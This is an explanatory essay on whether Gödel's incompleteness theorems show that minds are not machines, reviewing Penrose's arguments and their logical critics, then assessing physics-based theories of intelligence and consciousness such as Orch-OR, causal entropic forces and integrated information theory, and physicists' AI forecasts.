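Later logicians showed that Gödel was right to be cautious. Koellner describes a formal theory that grants Lucas and Penrose a very powerful idealised mind, which never makes a mistake and knows every truth of elementary logic, including some with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. One can prove Gödel's either-or conclusion in this theory. William Reinhardt showed that one can also assume, without contradiction, that the mind is equivalent to some machine. Timothy Carlson later showed that the mind can even *know* this without contradiction. A contradiction appears only if there is a particular machine that the mind knows itself to be equivalent to. The mind could therefore know that it is equivalent to some machine, but it could never find out which one by mathematical proof alone.

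So nobody can refute the mechanist thesis from these assumptions. Koellner thinks they cover everything that Lucas and the early Penrose relied on, though he can't be certain because neither man stated all his assumptions. Any argument from Gödel's theorem that minds aren't machines would need stronger assumptions.

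## Does Penrose's second argument do better?

Penrose's second argument is better than his first, but it fails because its assumptions contradict one another. It avoids the objection that defeated the first argument, and even Chalmers, who rejects it, found no quick refutation. Logicians who have studied it since then widely agree that it doesn't prove that minds aren't machines, but they agree less about which step is wrong.

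The argument comes near the end of chapter 3 of *Shadows of the Mind*, and Penrose sums it up in an imaginary conversation with a robot mathematician. He regarded it as the book's central new argument, and when he answered his nine critics in 1996, he was puzzled that only Chalmers had discussed it.

### The argument

Chalmers leaves out the robot. Let *F* be a formal system, and let "I am *F*" be short for the claim that *F* proves exactly what I can establish by mathematical reasoning. Let *F*′ be the system that results from adding "I am *F*" to *F* as an axiom. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

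1. Suppose that I am *F*, and that I know it.
2. I know that my own reasoning is sound, so I know that *F* is sound. Adding a true statement to a sound system gives another sound system, so I also know that *F*′ is sound.
3. Sound systems are consistent, so I know that the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, *F*′ can't prove that sentence.
5. But *F*′ is just *F* plus the information that I am *F*, and so am I. It should be able to prove whatever I can.
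6. This is a contradiction, so I am not *F*. Since *F* could be any formal system, I am not a formal system at all.

The move from *F* to *F*′ is clever because *F*′ includes the information that I am *F*. Without this move, a mechanist could say that I know the Gödel sentence of *F* only because I have that information and *F* lacks it.

Penrose's first argument required people to examine a program and see that it was sound, which they might be unable to do if the program was as complicated as a brain. In the second argument, the soundness of *F* follows from my confidence in my own reasoning and the supposition that *F* captures it, so nobody has to examine the program. Putnam's unreadable program the length of a telephone directory is therefore no longer an obstacle.

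As Chalmers states it, the argument shows only that I can't *know* that I am *F*. This would still be remarkable, because scientists could then never discover which program human mathematicians run. Penrose replied that he had claimed more. His mathematician doesn't need to believe that she is *F*. She reasons that *if* she is *F*, then *F*′ is sound and its Gödel sentence is true. That conditional is itself mathematical reasoning, so if she is *F*, then *F* can prove it. *F*′ has "I am *F*" as an axiom, so it can prove its own Gödel sentence, which is impossible. If this works, she can't be any formal system that she could write down and consider.

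### A contradiction without machines

Chalmers eventually decided that the weak point was the reasoner's certainty that its own reasoning is sound. He and Daryl McCullough, another of the nine critics, argue that this certainty leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. Chalmers credits McCullough with the central idea.

In this argument, to "believe" a statement is to be able to assert it with complete certainty. Chalmers makes four assumptions about a reasoner who knows elementary arithmetic:

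- (a) If I can assert *A*, I can assert that I believe *A*.
- (b) I can assert that if I believe *A*, and believe that *A* implies *C*, then I believe *C*.
- (c) I can assert that if I believe *A*, then I believe that I believe *A*.
- (d) I can assert that I don't believe a contradiction.

The first three mean roughly that the reasoner knows what it believes and knows that it can draw simple inferences. The fourth is its certainty that it is consistent. Gödel's coding method then supplies a sentence *G* that is equivalent to "I don't believe *G*". The method works even if no program could generate the reasoner's beliefs. Slightly shortened, the derivation is:

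1. *G* is true exactly when I don't believe *G*. (This is how the sentence was built.)
2. If I believe *G*, then I believe that I don't believe *G*. (From 1, a and b.)
3. If I believe *G*, then I believe that I do believe *G*. (From c.)
4. So if I believe *G*, I believe a contradiction. (From 2, 3 and b.)
5. I don't believe a contradiction. (From d.)
6. So I don't believe *G*. (From 4 and 5.)
7. So *G* is true. (From 1 and 6.)
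8. I have now asserted *G*, so I believe *G*. (From 7 and a.)

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. This is essentially Gödel's second theorem with "I believe" in place of "the system proves".

Penrose also derived a contradiction from several assumptions, and he blamed the assumption that the reasoner is a formal system. But (a) to (d) lead to a contradiction without that assumption, so he had no good reason to blame it. One could reject (a), (b) or (c) instead of (d), but they are harder to give up, and Chalmers thinks Penrose relies on them too. Chalmers concludes that we may well be sound, but can't be completely certain of it.

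McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, makes the same point with a thought experiment. A scientist puts probes in a subject's brain that read his beliefs and flash a "yes" or "no" light to show his answer to a question. She asks him, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If he believes that it won't, it flashes, and he is wrong. So if all his beliefs are true, the light won't flash, but he can't believe this. If he is sure that all his beliefs are true, he will conclude that the light won't flash, and he will be wrong. He can't reach the right answer by thinking harder, though everyone else in the room can know it.

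It still seems odd that a careful mathematician couldn't be certain that her reasoning is consistent, but McCullough explains how the problem would arise. Suppose the mathematician trusts Peano arithmetic, adds its Gödel sentence, trusts the result, and repeats the process. Each addition looks safe. Eventually she writes down the general rule she has been following and trusts that too. But if she writes down her whole method, including her habit of trusting whatever she has written down, the resulting system will prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it must be inconsistent. People can perhaps formalise their reasoning or be certain that it is sound, but they can't do both.

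If Penrose were right that we must be certain of our own soundness, his argument would rule out every mathematical theory of the mind, including non-computational ones. McCullough considers a theory whose axioms are all the truths of arithmetic together with the standard axioms of set theory. No program can list those axioms, yet if the theory is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. Penrose accepts that Gödel's reasoning extends well beyond computers. But he hopes that physics will explain the mind, and physical theories are mathematical, so ruling out all such theories is a serious problem for him.

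### Penrose's reply

Penrose thought it very likely that mathematicians could trust their own methods of proof, since the purpose of a proof is to produce belief. He argued that this trust leads to contradiction only if it extends to sentences of every kind. He therefore limited it to what he called P-sentences, each of which states that a particular computation never stops.

To show that this works, Penrose imagined a reasoner with a non-computational power to recognise which P-sentences are true. It asserts those and nothing else. It may privately reflect that everything it asserts is true without contradiction, because the troublesome sentence "I don't believe this sentence" isn't a P-sentence, so the reasoner never has to assert or deny it. He compared this with set theory, where mathematicians reason safely about sets of sets but get a contradiction from the set of all sets.

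Penrose is right that self-trust of this limited kind is consistent, and Chalmers's conclusion was too sweeping. But Penrose's argument needs more than limited self-trust. It depends on the statement "if I am *F*, then the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true", and "I am *F*" is a claim about what human mathematicians can establish, which is not a P-sentence. If *F* proves only P-sentences, it can't prove the statement, and the argument no longer produces a contradiction. If *F* proves other sentences too, the mathematician must trust her reasoning about her own reasoning, and the limit no longer prevents paradox.

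In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern reaches a similar result formally. If the assumptions cover only sentences of arithmetic, the step from the soundness of *F* to the soundness of *F*′ fails, and so does the step where the mathematician counts the crucial statement among the things she can prove. Penrose could look for a different limit that allows the crucial statement and excludes the paradoxical ones, but Stern found none that a machine could apply. The limit has to be one a machine could apply because the argument starts by supposing that the mathematician is a machine.

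In the same reply, Penrose said that his "real" reason for rejecting the view that the mind is computational was still the simpler argument he had drawn from Gödel's theorem as a student, not the second argument. Some people who shared his conclusion had told him that the longer arguments in *Shadows of the Mind* weakened the case. He also said he would like to hear a professional logician's opinion of the arguments, and several have since given theirs.

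### Can anyone make it precise?

The later work is about whether any exact theory of truth and human provability, meaning provability by the idealised mind, would make the argument valid. In Stern's reconstruction, Penrose needs the principles that whatever is humanly provable is true and that anyone who has proved a statement may conclude that it is humanly provable. The logicians John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the 1960s that these two principles are inconsistent if they apply to every sentence.

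The proof starts with a sentence *D* that is equivalent to "*D* is not humanly provable". If *D* were humanly provable, it would be true, and so not humanly provable. Therefore *D* is not humanly provable, so *D* is true. But this reasoning proves *D*, so *D* is also humanly provable, which is a contradiction.

Stern credits Chalmers and the philosopher Stewart Shapiro with noticing earlier that Penrose's principles conflict in this way. A standard way to avoid such paradoxes is to split provability into levels, so that statements at each level can refer only to the levels below. Shapiro and Stern both think this wouldn't help Penrose, because the same problem returns at every level and he never reaches a conclusion about the mind as a whole.

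Gödel hoped that solving the paradoxes would lead to a proof that the mind isn't a machine. Koellner (2018) tests that hope in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, using a formal theory called DTK, in which "true" and "provable" can apply to sentences that contain those words. DTK avoids contradiction by treating paradoxical sentences as indeterminate, meaning neither true nor false. Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. Gödel's conclusion that either the mind is not a machine or some mathematical questions are beyond any human mind is provable there, but neither alternative can be proved or refuted on its own. Stronger principles about human provability don't change this, and Koellner gives reasons to think that a different plausible theory of truth wouldn't either.

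In DTK, some rules hold only for determinate sentences, and Koellner argues that Penrose twice applies such a rule to an indeterminate one. Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, disagree, arguing that both steps are legitimate if one interprets the sentences as being about arithmetic. However, this interpretation weakens the conclusion. There might still be a formal system that proves all the arithmetic people can know, but if there is, people also know at least one truth outside arithmetic that it can't derive. A mechanist could accept that, since Penrose wanted to rule out a program equal to us in arithmetic.

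In a later paper, *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, Corradini and Galvan (2024) point out that a mind and a machine could differ because the machine might prove statements of arithmetic that no human could ever establish. In that case, people could never know that the machine was consistent.

Stern criticises Koellner's version of the argument for omitting a principle that Penrose needs: if *A* is true and "if *A* then *C*" is true, then *C* is true. Restoring this principle, along with the equally natural assumption that truth behaves normally for arithmetic, makes the argument's assumptions inconsistent. Stern concludes that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation of the argument.

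A different argument does reach Penrose's conclusion. In *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?*, Stern (2018) uses a theory of truth called KF and a liar sentence *L*, which is equivalent to "*L* is not true". Any system that includes ordinary logic proves "*L* or not *L*". If the mind matched such a system, it would prove this too, and since whatever the mind proves is true, "*L* or not *L*" would be true. In KF, an "or" statement is true only if one of its halves is true, and each half of this one leads to a contradiction. So the mind doesn't match any such system.

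Stern doesn't find this a convincing case against mechanism, because KF proves some sentences that are not true according to KF itself. The argument is also strange for an admirer of the human mind to use, because the mind in it differs from the machine by being unable to prove a simple law of logic that the machine can prove.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what is wrong with the argument. Even Corradini and Galvan, who defend more of Penrose's reasoning than the others do, call the argument partially inconclusive. Chalmers blames the reasoner's certainty about itself, and Stern blames naive ideas of truth and provability. These complaints are closely related, because a mathematician who is certain that everything she can prove is true, including statements about what she can prove, is using an unrestricted notion of truth. Stern suggests that opponents of mechanism may need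 an argument that doesn't use Gödel's theorem.

### Penrose on today's AI

Penrose still appeals to Gödel's theorem when he talks about current AI. Windows Central's *Nobel laureate claims "AI will not be conscious"* reports that he considers "artificial intelligence" the wrong name, because he thinks intelligence requires consciousness and these systems have none. The article also quotes him as saying that the devices will not be conscious "unless they bring new ideas".

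Penrose's complaint about the name is largely about how to use the word "intelligent". Tegmark applies it to anything that accomplishes complex goals, whether or not it is aware, while Penrose applies it only to things that are aware. Either usage is acceptable, but on Penrose's, a system could outperform every human at every task and still not count as intelligent, so we can't infer what AI will be able to do from his denial that it is intelligent.

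Gödel's theorem doesn't settle whether AI is conscious either. Chalmers separates three questions that Penrose treats as one: what it takes to simulate what a brain does, what it takes to produce consciousness, and what it takes to explain consciousness. A successful argument from Gödel would answer only part of the first, by showing that no program could simulate a human mathematician. To draw a conclusion about consciousness, Penrose would have to add that the part of mathematical thinking no program can simulate depends on consciousness. The failure of his arguments doesn't show that chatbots are conscious, since someone can consistently think that a computer could imitate everything a brain does and feel nothing.

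The remark about new ideas is ambiguous. In its headline, Windows Central took it to mean that AI might become conscious by developing ideas of its own. That would be a surprising concession, because Penrose has argued for decades that no computation could be conscious, however inventive its output. He may instead have meant that the designers need new ideas, such as a device that uses physics no computer can simulate. That reading fits his theory much better.

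### Does AI mathematics count against him?

AI systems can now prove theorems that no human had proved, but this doesn't refute Penrose's main conclusion, which concerns what an idealised mind could prove with unlimited time. For any finite list of theorems, there is a program that prints it. So even if an AI system proved every theorem ever published, there might still be truths that an idealised human could establish and no program could.

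For the same reason, a chatbot that gets a proof wrong doesn't support Penrose's argument, and neither do the achievements of human mathematicians, who have also proved only finitely many theorems. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* explicitly sets aside the performance of actual minds and the ability to be creative. Gödel's theorem doesn't help to determine whether AI systems have new ideas.

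Much of Penrose's case also depends on the claim that it is implausible for any process of evolution or training to produce a program with human mathematical understanding. Neural networks that do original mathematics are a reason to take that possibility more seriously. Penrose could answer that they learned from human proofs and so borrowed human understanding. That is fair up to a point, but human students learn from other people's proofs too.

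A harder test for AI would be finding good new axioms. A simple program that lists every possible proof in order will eventually reach any theorem that follows from axioms mathematicians already accept, so an AI system that proves such a theorem has only got there faster. Penrose thinks the special human ability is seeing that one can trust a set of rules and therefore go beyond it. If an AI system proposed an axiom and gave reasons that persuaded sceptical set theorists, a program would have done, at least once, the kind of thing he attributes to non-computational understanding.

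Penrose could still say that no program could keep doing it for ever, but no human will either. He conceded in 1996 that real mathematicians might be computational even if the ideal they strive for isn't. If they are, logic gives no reason to doubt that a computer could equal the best of them.

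## Can a theory from physics explain intelligence or consciousness?

No theory from physics has explained intelligence or consciousness so far, though physicists keep proposing new ones. Orch-OR, which Penrose developed with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, makes definite claims about what happens inside neurons, but the evidence for them is weak. Other theories, including Tegmark's account of consciousness as a state of matter, are so general that they predict very little until someone adds details from outside the theory.

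### Intelligence as keeping options open

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules can be arranged in many more ways when coiled than when straight. Physicists call this an entropic force. Entropy measures, roughly, how many arrangements are available. The force is *F* = *T*∇*S*, where *T* is the temperature, *S* is the entropy, and ∇*S* points in the direction *S* rises fastest.

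Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, kept this formula but changed what *S* counts. Wissner-Gross is a physicist and Freer a mathematician. Their *S* is the entropy of all the paths a system might take from its present state over some fixed period τ:

*S* = −*k* ∑ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each path and *k* is a constant. (The paper uses an integral, since real paths vary continuously.) If there are *N* equally likely paths, *S* is *k* ln *N*. The force therefore pushes the system towards states from which many different futures are possible, and *T* becomes an adjustable number that sets the strength of the force. The force needs some randomness, since a fully predictable system has only one future.

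They simulated the force in four simple systems. In one, a pole hung from a cart, and the force acted only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it upright. They say this is because an upright pole can easily be swung to any other angle, so more futures are within reach.

Another simulation imitated tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A large disk stood for the animal, and a small disk stuck in a narrow tube stood for an object it wanted. The large disk knocked a second small disk into the tube, which freed the stuck one so that the large disk could push it around. The calculation counted the possible movements of every disk, so freeing the stuck one greatly increased the number of possible futures. In a third test, two disks pulled on a string together to bring an object within reach.

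The paper suggests this might be the basis of a "potentially universal" model of adaptive behaviour. Wissner-Gross went further in Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), calling the work "a grand unified theory of intelligence" and saying that the software chose its own objectives. Entropica, a company he had founded, said in a promotional video that the software could earn money trading stocks without being told to. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), found the video "rather over the top".

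The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked all this in a *New Yorker* essay, which the blog phymath999 (2014) reposted. They called the physics "make-believe", since a real gas particle doesn't head for the middle of its box and no law of nature makes an unaided cart balance a pole. Ball replied that physicists often ask what would happen if a system obeyed some invented rule, and that this is a good way to develop intuitions. That seems a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't cover Wissner-Gross's claim, in an email to Marcus and Davis, that the forces are a model for explaining how people and animals behave. Supporting that claim would take evidence from people and animals.

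Marcus and Davis made a stronger objection when they said that the theory gives the right answer only if the problem is set up in the right way. Apes grab grapes rather than cucumbers and don't wait forever to keep their options open, and people who marry deliberately give up options. Whether eating a grape increases the number of futures open to an ape depends on the period considered. Over the next minute it might reduce the number, because the ape can no longer eat that grape later. Over a month it helps keep the ape alive, and a defender could say that a fed ape has more futures than a hungry one. The theory's predictions therefore depend on the time horizon τ and on which differences between futures count, and the theory gives no rule for choosing either.

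The idea has something in common with Omohundro's argument about survival and resources. Having more options is useful for most purposes, which is probably why the disks look clever. But an agent that only collected options would have no reason to use them.

The neurophysicist Hilbert Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, found a more technical problem. Suppose a system moves in small steps, each with a predictable part and some random noise. The entropy of a whole path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. The predictable part shifts where a step is likely to land, but the spread around that point, and so the step's entropy, depends only on the noise. If the noise is the same everywhere, every starting state has the same *S*, so ∇*S* is zero and there is no force.

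Kappen concluded that the formula can't explain the behaviour of the cart or the particle in the box. He said it might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles if the calculation left out some of the moving parts, though the paper doesn't say this is necessary. The simulated carts did balance their poles, so if Kappen is right, something other than the published formula must have produced that result, perhaps a detail of how the program estimated the diversity of paths.

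Even if the formula works, it leaves out the hardest part of intelligence, which is learning to predict how the world will respond. A system needs an accurate model of those responses to count its possible futures. The disks' program had one because the researchers had written the rules of the disks' world. The paper says real agents might use learned models, but doesn't explain how they would learn them.

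Ball quotes Davis on why the two sides valued the paper so differently. Davis thought that physicists like a short equation that produces something resembling intelligence, while psychologists and AI researchers hardly care whether a theory is short and want it to explain or compute as much as the best existing ones.

### Orch-OR

Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem led him to look for a physical process that no computer could simulate, and he thought he had found one in quantum mechanics. A quantum object can be in a superposition, a combination of two or more states, such as being in two places at once. People never see superpositions of large objects, and physicists disagree about why.

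Penrose thinks gravity causes quantum superpositions to collapse. A mass in two places at once would curve space and time in two different ways. He proposes that this combination is unstable and collapses into one state after a time of about ħ/*E*, where ħ is a constant of quantum mechanics and *E* is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. Since *E* is tiny for a single atom and large for a cat, an atom can stay in superposition almost indefinitely but a cat can't.

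Hameroff suggested that this might happen in the brain's microtubules, hollow tubes that form part of the internal scaffolding of cells. Their walls are made of tubulin, a protein that can change shape. According to Orch-OR, many tubulin molecules enter a shared superposition of shapes, and gravity eventually collapses it. Each collapse produces a moment of consciousness, and its outcome follows no rule a computer could apply. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński calculate in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that a superposition of a billion tubulins would collapse after half a second. That would involve about 1,000 neurons if a tenth of the tubulin in each took part.

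The superposition has to survive until gravity can act. Air molecules, water and stray ions interact with an object and in effect record which state it is in, and it then behaves like an ordinary, classical object. Physicists call this decoherence, and preventing it is the main reason many quantum computers operate close to absolute zero.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how long superpositions could last in a warm brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron that was both firing and not firing would have all those ions on both sides at once, and collisions with other ions or water would destroy this superposition in about 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds. He estimated about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds for microtubules. Thinking takes between a hundredth of a second and a second, more than ten billion times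 longer than either estimate, so he concluded that the brain is a classical system.

His estimate for microtubules comes from a formula in which the survival time is proportional to

*a*<sup>3</sup>√*T* / (*N* *s*)

where *a* is the distance to the nearest stray ion, *T* is the temperature, *N* is the number of charges in superposition and *s* is the distance between their two positions.

Hagan and colleagues, who include Hameroff, objected to much of this. They agreed that no neuron is ever in a superposition of firing and not firing, but said that Orch-OR had never claimed this. They also said that Tegmark had analysed the wrong process in microtubules, a kink of electric charge in a superposition of two places along the tube. He had therefore set *s* to at least 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule, whereas in Orch-OR each atomic nucleus is displaced only by about its own diameter,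 roughly ten million times less. They added that the formula makes superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, the opposite of what experiments find. They estimated that the superpositions last 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds.

Tegmark should have analysed the theory as its authors had stated it, and a correction by a factor of at least 100 million is embarrassing. But the corrected time is still 5,000 to 50,000 times shorter than half a second. A larger group of tubulins would collapse sooner, but it would also be more exposed to disturbance from its surroundings. Hagan and colleagues closed most of the gap by supposing that ordered water and a gel shield the microtubules, which raises the time to between a hundredth and a tenth of a second. This shielding is a further hypothesis that needs its own evidence. The physicists Rosa and Faber reviewed the dispute in *Quantum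 Models of Mind* and concluded that Orch-OR is incompatible with decoherence, but they didn't accept that Tegmark had ruled out every quantum theory of the brain.

### Testing it on rats

Hameroff's interest in microtubules is connected with his work as an anaesthetist. If consciousness depends on quantum effects in microtubules, anaesthetics should work by damping those effects. A drug that stabilises microtubules might then make an animal harder to anaesthetise.

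Khan, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024) by repeatedly exposing eight rats to the anaesthetic isoflurane and timing how long each took to stop righting itself when turned on its back. After an injection of epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average, and seven of the eight were slower. The researchers who did the timing didn't know which injections contained the drug.

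The sessions with the drug all came after the sessions without it, which weakens the design because rats can become tolerant to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. But four other rats that never received the drug also slowed down by 69 seconds over about ten weeks. When the researchers left out eight unusual measurements, the 95% confidence interval for the drug's effect was 13 to 43 seconds, so a tolerance effect of 40 seconds would cover nearly all of it. They regard 40 seconds as a deliberately high estimate, and the drug may well have had some effect. A second group of rats given dummy injections on the same schedule would have made the result much more convincing.

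Later work has made it more likely that the effect is real. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review, reports that another study broadly replicated the finding with different drugs that act on microtubules. *Conscious active inference II*, from the same laboratory as the rat study, says that an experiment on mice "dramatically" confirmed the finding.

Even if microtubules play a part in anaesthesia, they also carry materials around inside neurons, so disturbing them could affect consciousness in an entirely classical way. Khan and colleagues accept that their results may fit classical theories too, but argue that the experiment still favours Orch-OR, because Orch-OR predicted the effect and the classical theories made no prediction about it. This argument is reasonable but adds only a little support for Orch-OR, because the prediction uses only the claim that microtubules matter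 and none of the theory's physics.

Other experiments look for the quantum effects themselves. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes one that measured how far energy travels through microtubules after light excites them. The distance was 6.6 nanometres, and two anaesthetics reduced it to 5.6 and 5.8. This is the direction Orch-OR predicts. But a single tubulin unit is about eight nanometres long, and the theory needs a billion of them to act together. The experiment also concerned excited electrons, not a protein in two shapes at once.

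### Testing collapse by gravity

Experiments that don't involve brains have also tested the idea that gravity causes collapse. In the Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi's version, collapse constantly jolts particles, and jolted charged particles should give off faint radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where rock blocks most cosmic rays. They reported in 2020 that they had found too little of it for the simplest version of Diósi's model to be right. The result doesn't rule out Penrose's own proposal, but only because that proposal is less specific about how collapse happens and doesn't require particles to be jolted.

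A more direct test would be to put a small solid object in two places at once and see whether the superposition ends when ħ/*E* predicts. Physicists have been working towards this for more than twenty years. If the superposition lasted far longer than predicted, Penrose would be wrong about gravity, and Orch-OR would be wrong too. Confirming the prediction would be a major discovery in physics, but it wouldn't show that the same thing happens in microtubules or has anything to do with consciousness.

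None of these experiments tests the claim Penrose cares about most, that the outcome of a collapse is non-computable. It isn't clear that any experiment could, since for any finite list of outcomes there is a program that prints it, just as there is for any finite list of theorems.

### Consciousness as a state of matter

Tegmark thinks that consciousness depends on how matter processes information and needs no special physics. He started from integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of information and measures it with a quantity called phi (Φ). Roughly, Φ measures how much the behaviour of a whole system depends on the connections that are cut when it is divided in two at its weakest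 point. A million separate light sensors in a camera have a Φ of zero as a group, because cutting them apart changes nothing. A brain's parts depend heavily on one another, so its Φ should be high.

Tegmark (2014), in *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, extends this from networks of neurons to any physical system, including quantum ones. He suggests that conscious matter, which he calls "perceptronium", is a state of matter like liquids and solids, distinguished by four principles. It must be able to store a lot of information, process it, form an integrated whole, and be fairly independent of its surroundings.

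Tegmark hoped that this would also help with a puzzle in physics. Quantum mechanics allows one to divide the world into parts in endlessly many ways, most of which look nothing like tables and chairs. He asked why conscious observers perceive the particular division that gives separate objects in space. He suggested that only some divisions may contain anything that satisfies the four principles.

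Tegmark reports that his calculations revealed a serious problem for the theory. The more tightly the parts of a system constrain one another, the fewer different states the whole can be in, so there is a tradeoff between integration and information. He found that a Hopfield network, a standard model of memory, could hold only about 37 bits of integrated information even with as many neurons as a human brain. A short sentence contains more than that. The problem was worse in the quantum version. He calls this the integration paradox and doesn't claim to have solved it.

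### Aaronson's grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubted IIT, and Tegmark challenged him to back up his doubts with a calculation. Aaronson did so in 2014 in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, where he easily found systems that are obviously not conscious but have a very large Φ. One is a circuit that applies a simple error-correcting code of the sort used on compact discs. He wrote in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that, according to IIT, a large enough circuit of this kind would be vastly more conscious than a human being.

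A plain square grid of identical logic gates can also have a large Φ, even if it does nothing that anyone would call thinking. Any cut that divides the grid into two similar halves breaks about as many connections as there are gates along one side, so Φ grows without limit as the grid gets larger.

Tononi accepted this conclusion and wrote Aaronson a 14-page defence of the conscious grid. He argues that intuitions about grids don't count against a theory derived from the nature of experience. A theory can overturn intuitions, as relativity did, but astronomers could check relativity's predictions. Nobody has a consciousness meter to point at the grid, as Aaronson points out in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* (2019). He also complained on his blog that Tononi was happy to rely on intuition when it helped. IIT's supporters count it as a success that the theory gives a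 low Φ to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that people can lose without losing consciousness.

The philosopher Adam Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, raises a different difficulty. If a grid has ten times the Φ of your brain, IIT implies that it has ten times your "amount" of consciousness, and it is hard to say what that means. One pain can be more intense than another, and one person can be more alert than another, but these are different scales, and Φ doesn't obviously measure either.

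According to *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023), Tegmark treats his principles as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. He can therefore say that the grid satisfies them without being conscious. But then the theory can at most rule systems out, so it can't identify which systems are conscious.

Many specialists are hostile to IIT. In September 2023 more than 100 researchers, including prominent neuroscientists, signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. That label was too harsh, because supporters of IIT have made some predictions about the brain and let rivals help test them. In a large study published in 2025, the researchers didn't find the sustained synchronised activity at the back of the brain that IIT had predicted. But a supporter could abandon that prediction and keep Φ, because the prediction depends on extra assumptions about how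 the brain is wired.

### A principle that fits everything

The charge that a theory can fit any result comes up most often with the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed using mathematics borrowed from physics. Friston holds that living things survive by avoiding surprise, which for a fish would include being out of water. If a creature's internal model gives probability *p* to what it is sensing, its surprise is −ln *p*. Free energy is never smaller than the surprise and is easier to compute. A creature can reduce its free energy by improving its model or by acting so that the world matches its expectations.

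Critics asked why, in that case, animals don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The standard answer is that creatures like us expect to eat and explore, so a dark room would soon surprise us. But one could explain anything an animal did this way, by choosing suitable expectations. Friston accepts that the principle can't be falsified, and compares it with the principle of least action in physics, which also gives no specific predictions until someone describes a particular system. The comparison is fair, but physicists trust least action because, with the right descriptions, it has given exact and correct predictions for centuries. The free energy principle has no comparable record.

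This is a common problem with theories that aim to cover every intelligent or conscious system. Someone has to decide what counts as an option, which scale to measure Φ at, or what an animal expects, and the predictions depend mostly on those decisions. Orch-OR is more specific, so experimenters have been able to test it. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate a language model's error to its size, data and computing power, have predicted well, but only for one measurable quantity in one type of system.

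### Have any of these theories helped with AI?

Empowerment, a relative of causal entropic forces, is the nearest thing to a success. It measures how much an agent's actions affect what it will later observe. This is better than counting possible futures, because a leaf in a storm has many of them and no control over which one happens. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the idea to work by Klyubin and colleagues in 2005, eight years before Wissner-Gross and Freer's paper. *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a family of methods that use it to make AI agents explore without being given a reward.

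Researchers also build agents on Friston's principle. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) tested such an agent in a simulated grid with food, alongside one that maximised empowerment and one that tried to occupy as many future paths as possible. The agents behaved quite differently, although their aims sound much alike. The grid was a very small world, however. Marcus and Davis said in 2013 that nobody need take causal entropic forces seriously as AI until they could compete with the best existing methods. Today's leading systems are LLMs, which their developers built without any of these theories.

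Physicists might still find a way to measure AI systems even if they can't say how to build them. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence as the useful work a system does on its surroundings divided by the information it irreversibly uses up. The definition applies to any system, however it works inside. But this ratio doesn't show whether a particular model can write secure software or help someone make a weapon, which is mostly what developers and regulators want to know.

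The theories disagree about whether an AI system is conscious. Orch-OR implies that no ordinary computer can be conscious. Under IIT, the answer depends on the physical wiring of the chips, so the same chatbot could be conscious on one machine and not on another, while giving identical replies on both. Talking to the chatbot could not show which theory was right.

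## How accurate have physicists' AI forecasts been?

Physicists have a mixed record on AI, and few of them have made forecasts precise enough to grade. Kaku has made more than most. He was fairly accurate about gadgets, wrongly expected the age of silicon chips to end by about 2020, and was usually vague about AI itself. AI specialists haven't been very accurate either, and in recent years they have tended to underestimate progress.

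Grading a forecast requires a baseline for comparison, as well as a date and a clearly defined outcome, because a forecast can come true without showing any skill. Anyone who said in 2010 that computers would be faster by 2020 was right, but only had to extend a trend. Even simple baselines can be hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. On the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat two rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

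According to *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), even an AI forecast with a date and a number can become hard to grade, because researchers revise their tests in ways that don't always keep scores comparable.

### Kaku's gadgets

In the first chapter of his book *Visions* (1997), Kaku writes that physicists have been "particularly successful at predicting the broad outlines of the future". He argues that scientists now know the basic laws of matter, life and computation, so they can see roughly where research is going. He also interviewed over 150 scientists and claimed to report their emerging consensus. *Masters of the Universe*, Reason's review of the book, calls the claim of consensus "Baloney" because scientists disagreed widely about the prospects of AI, fusion and several of his other subjects.

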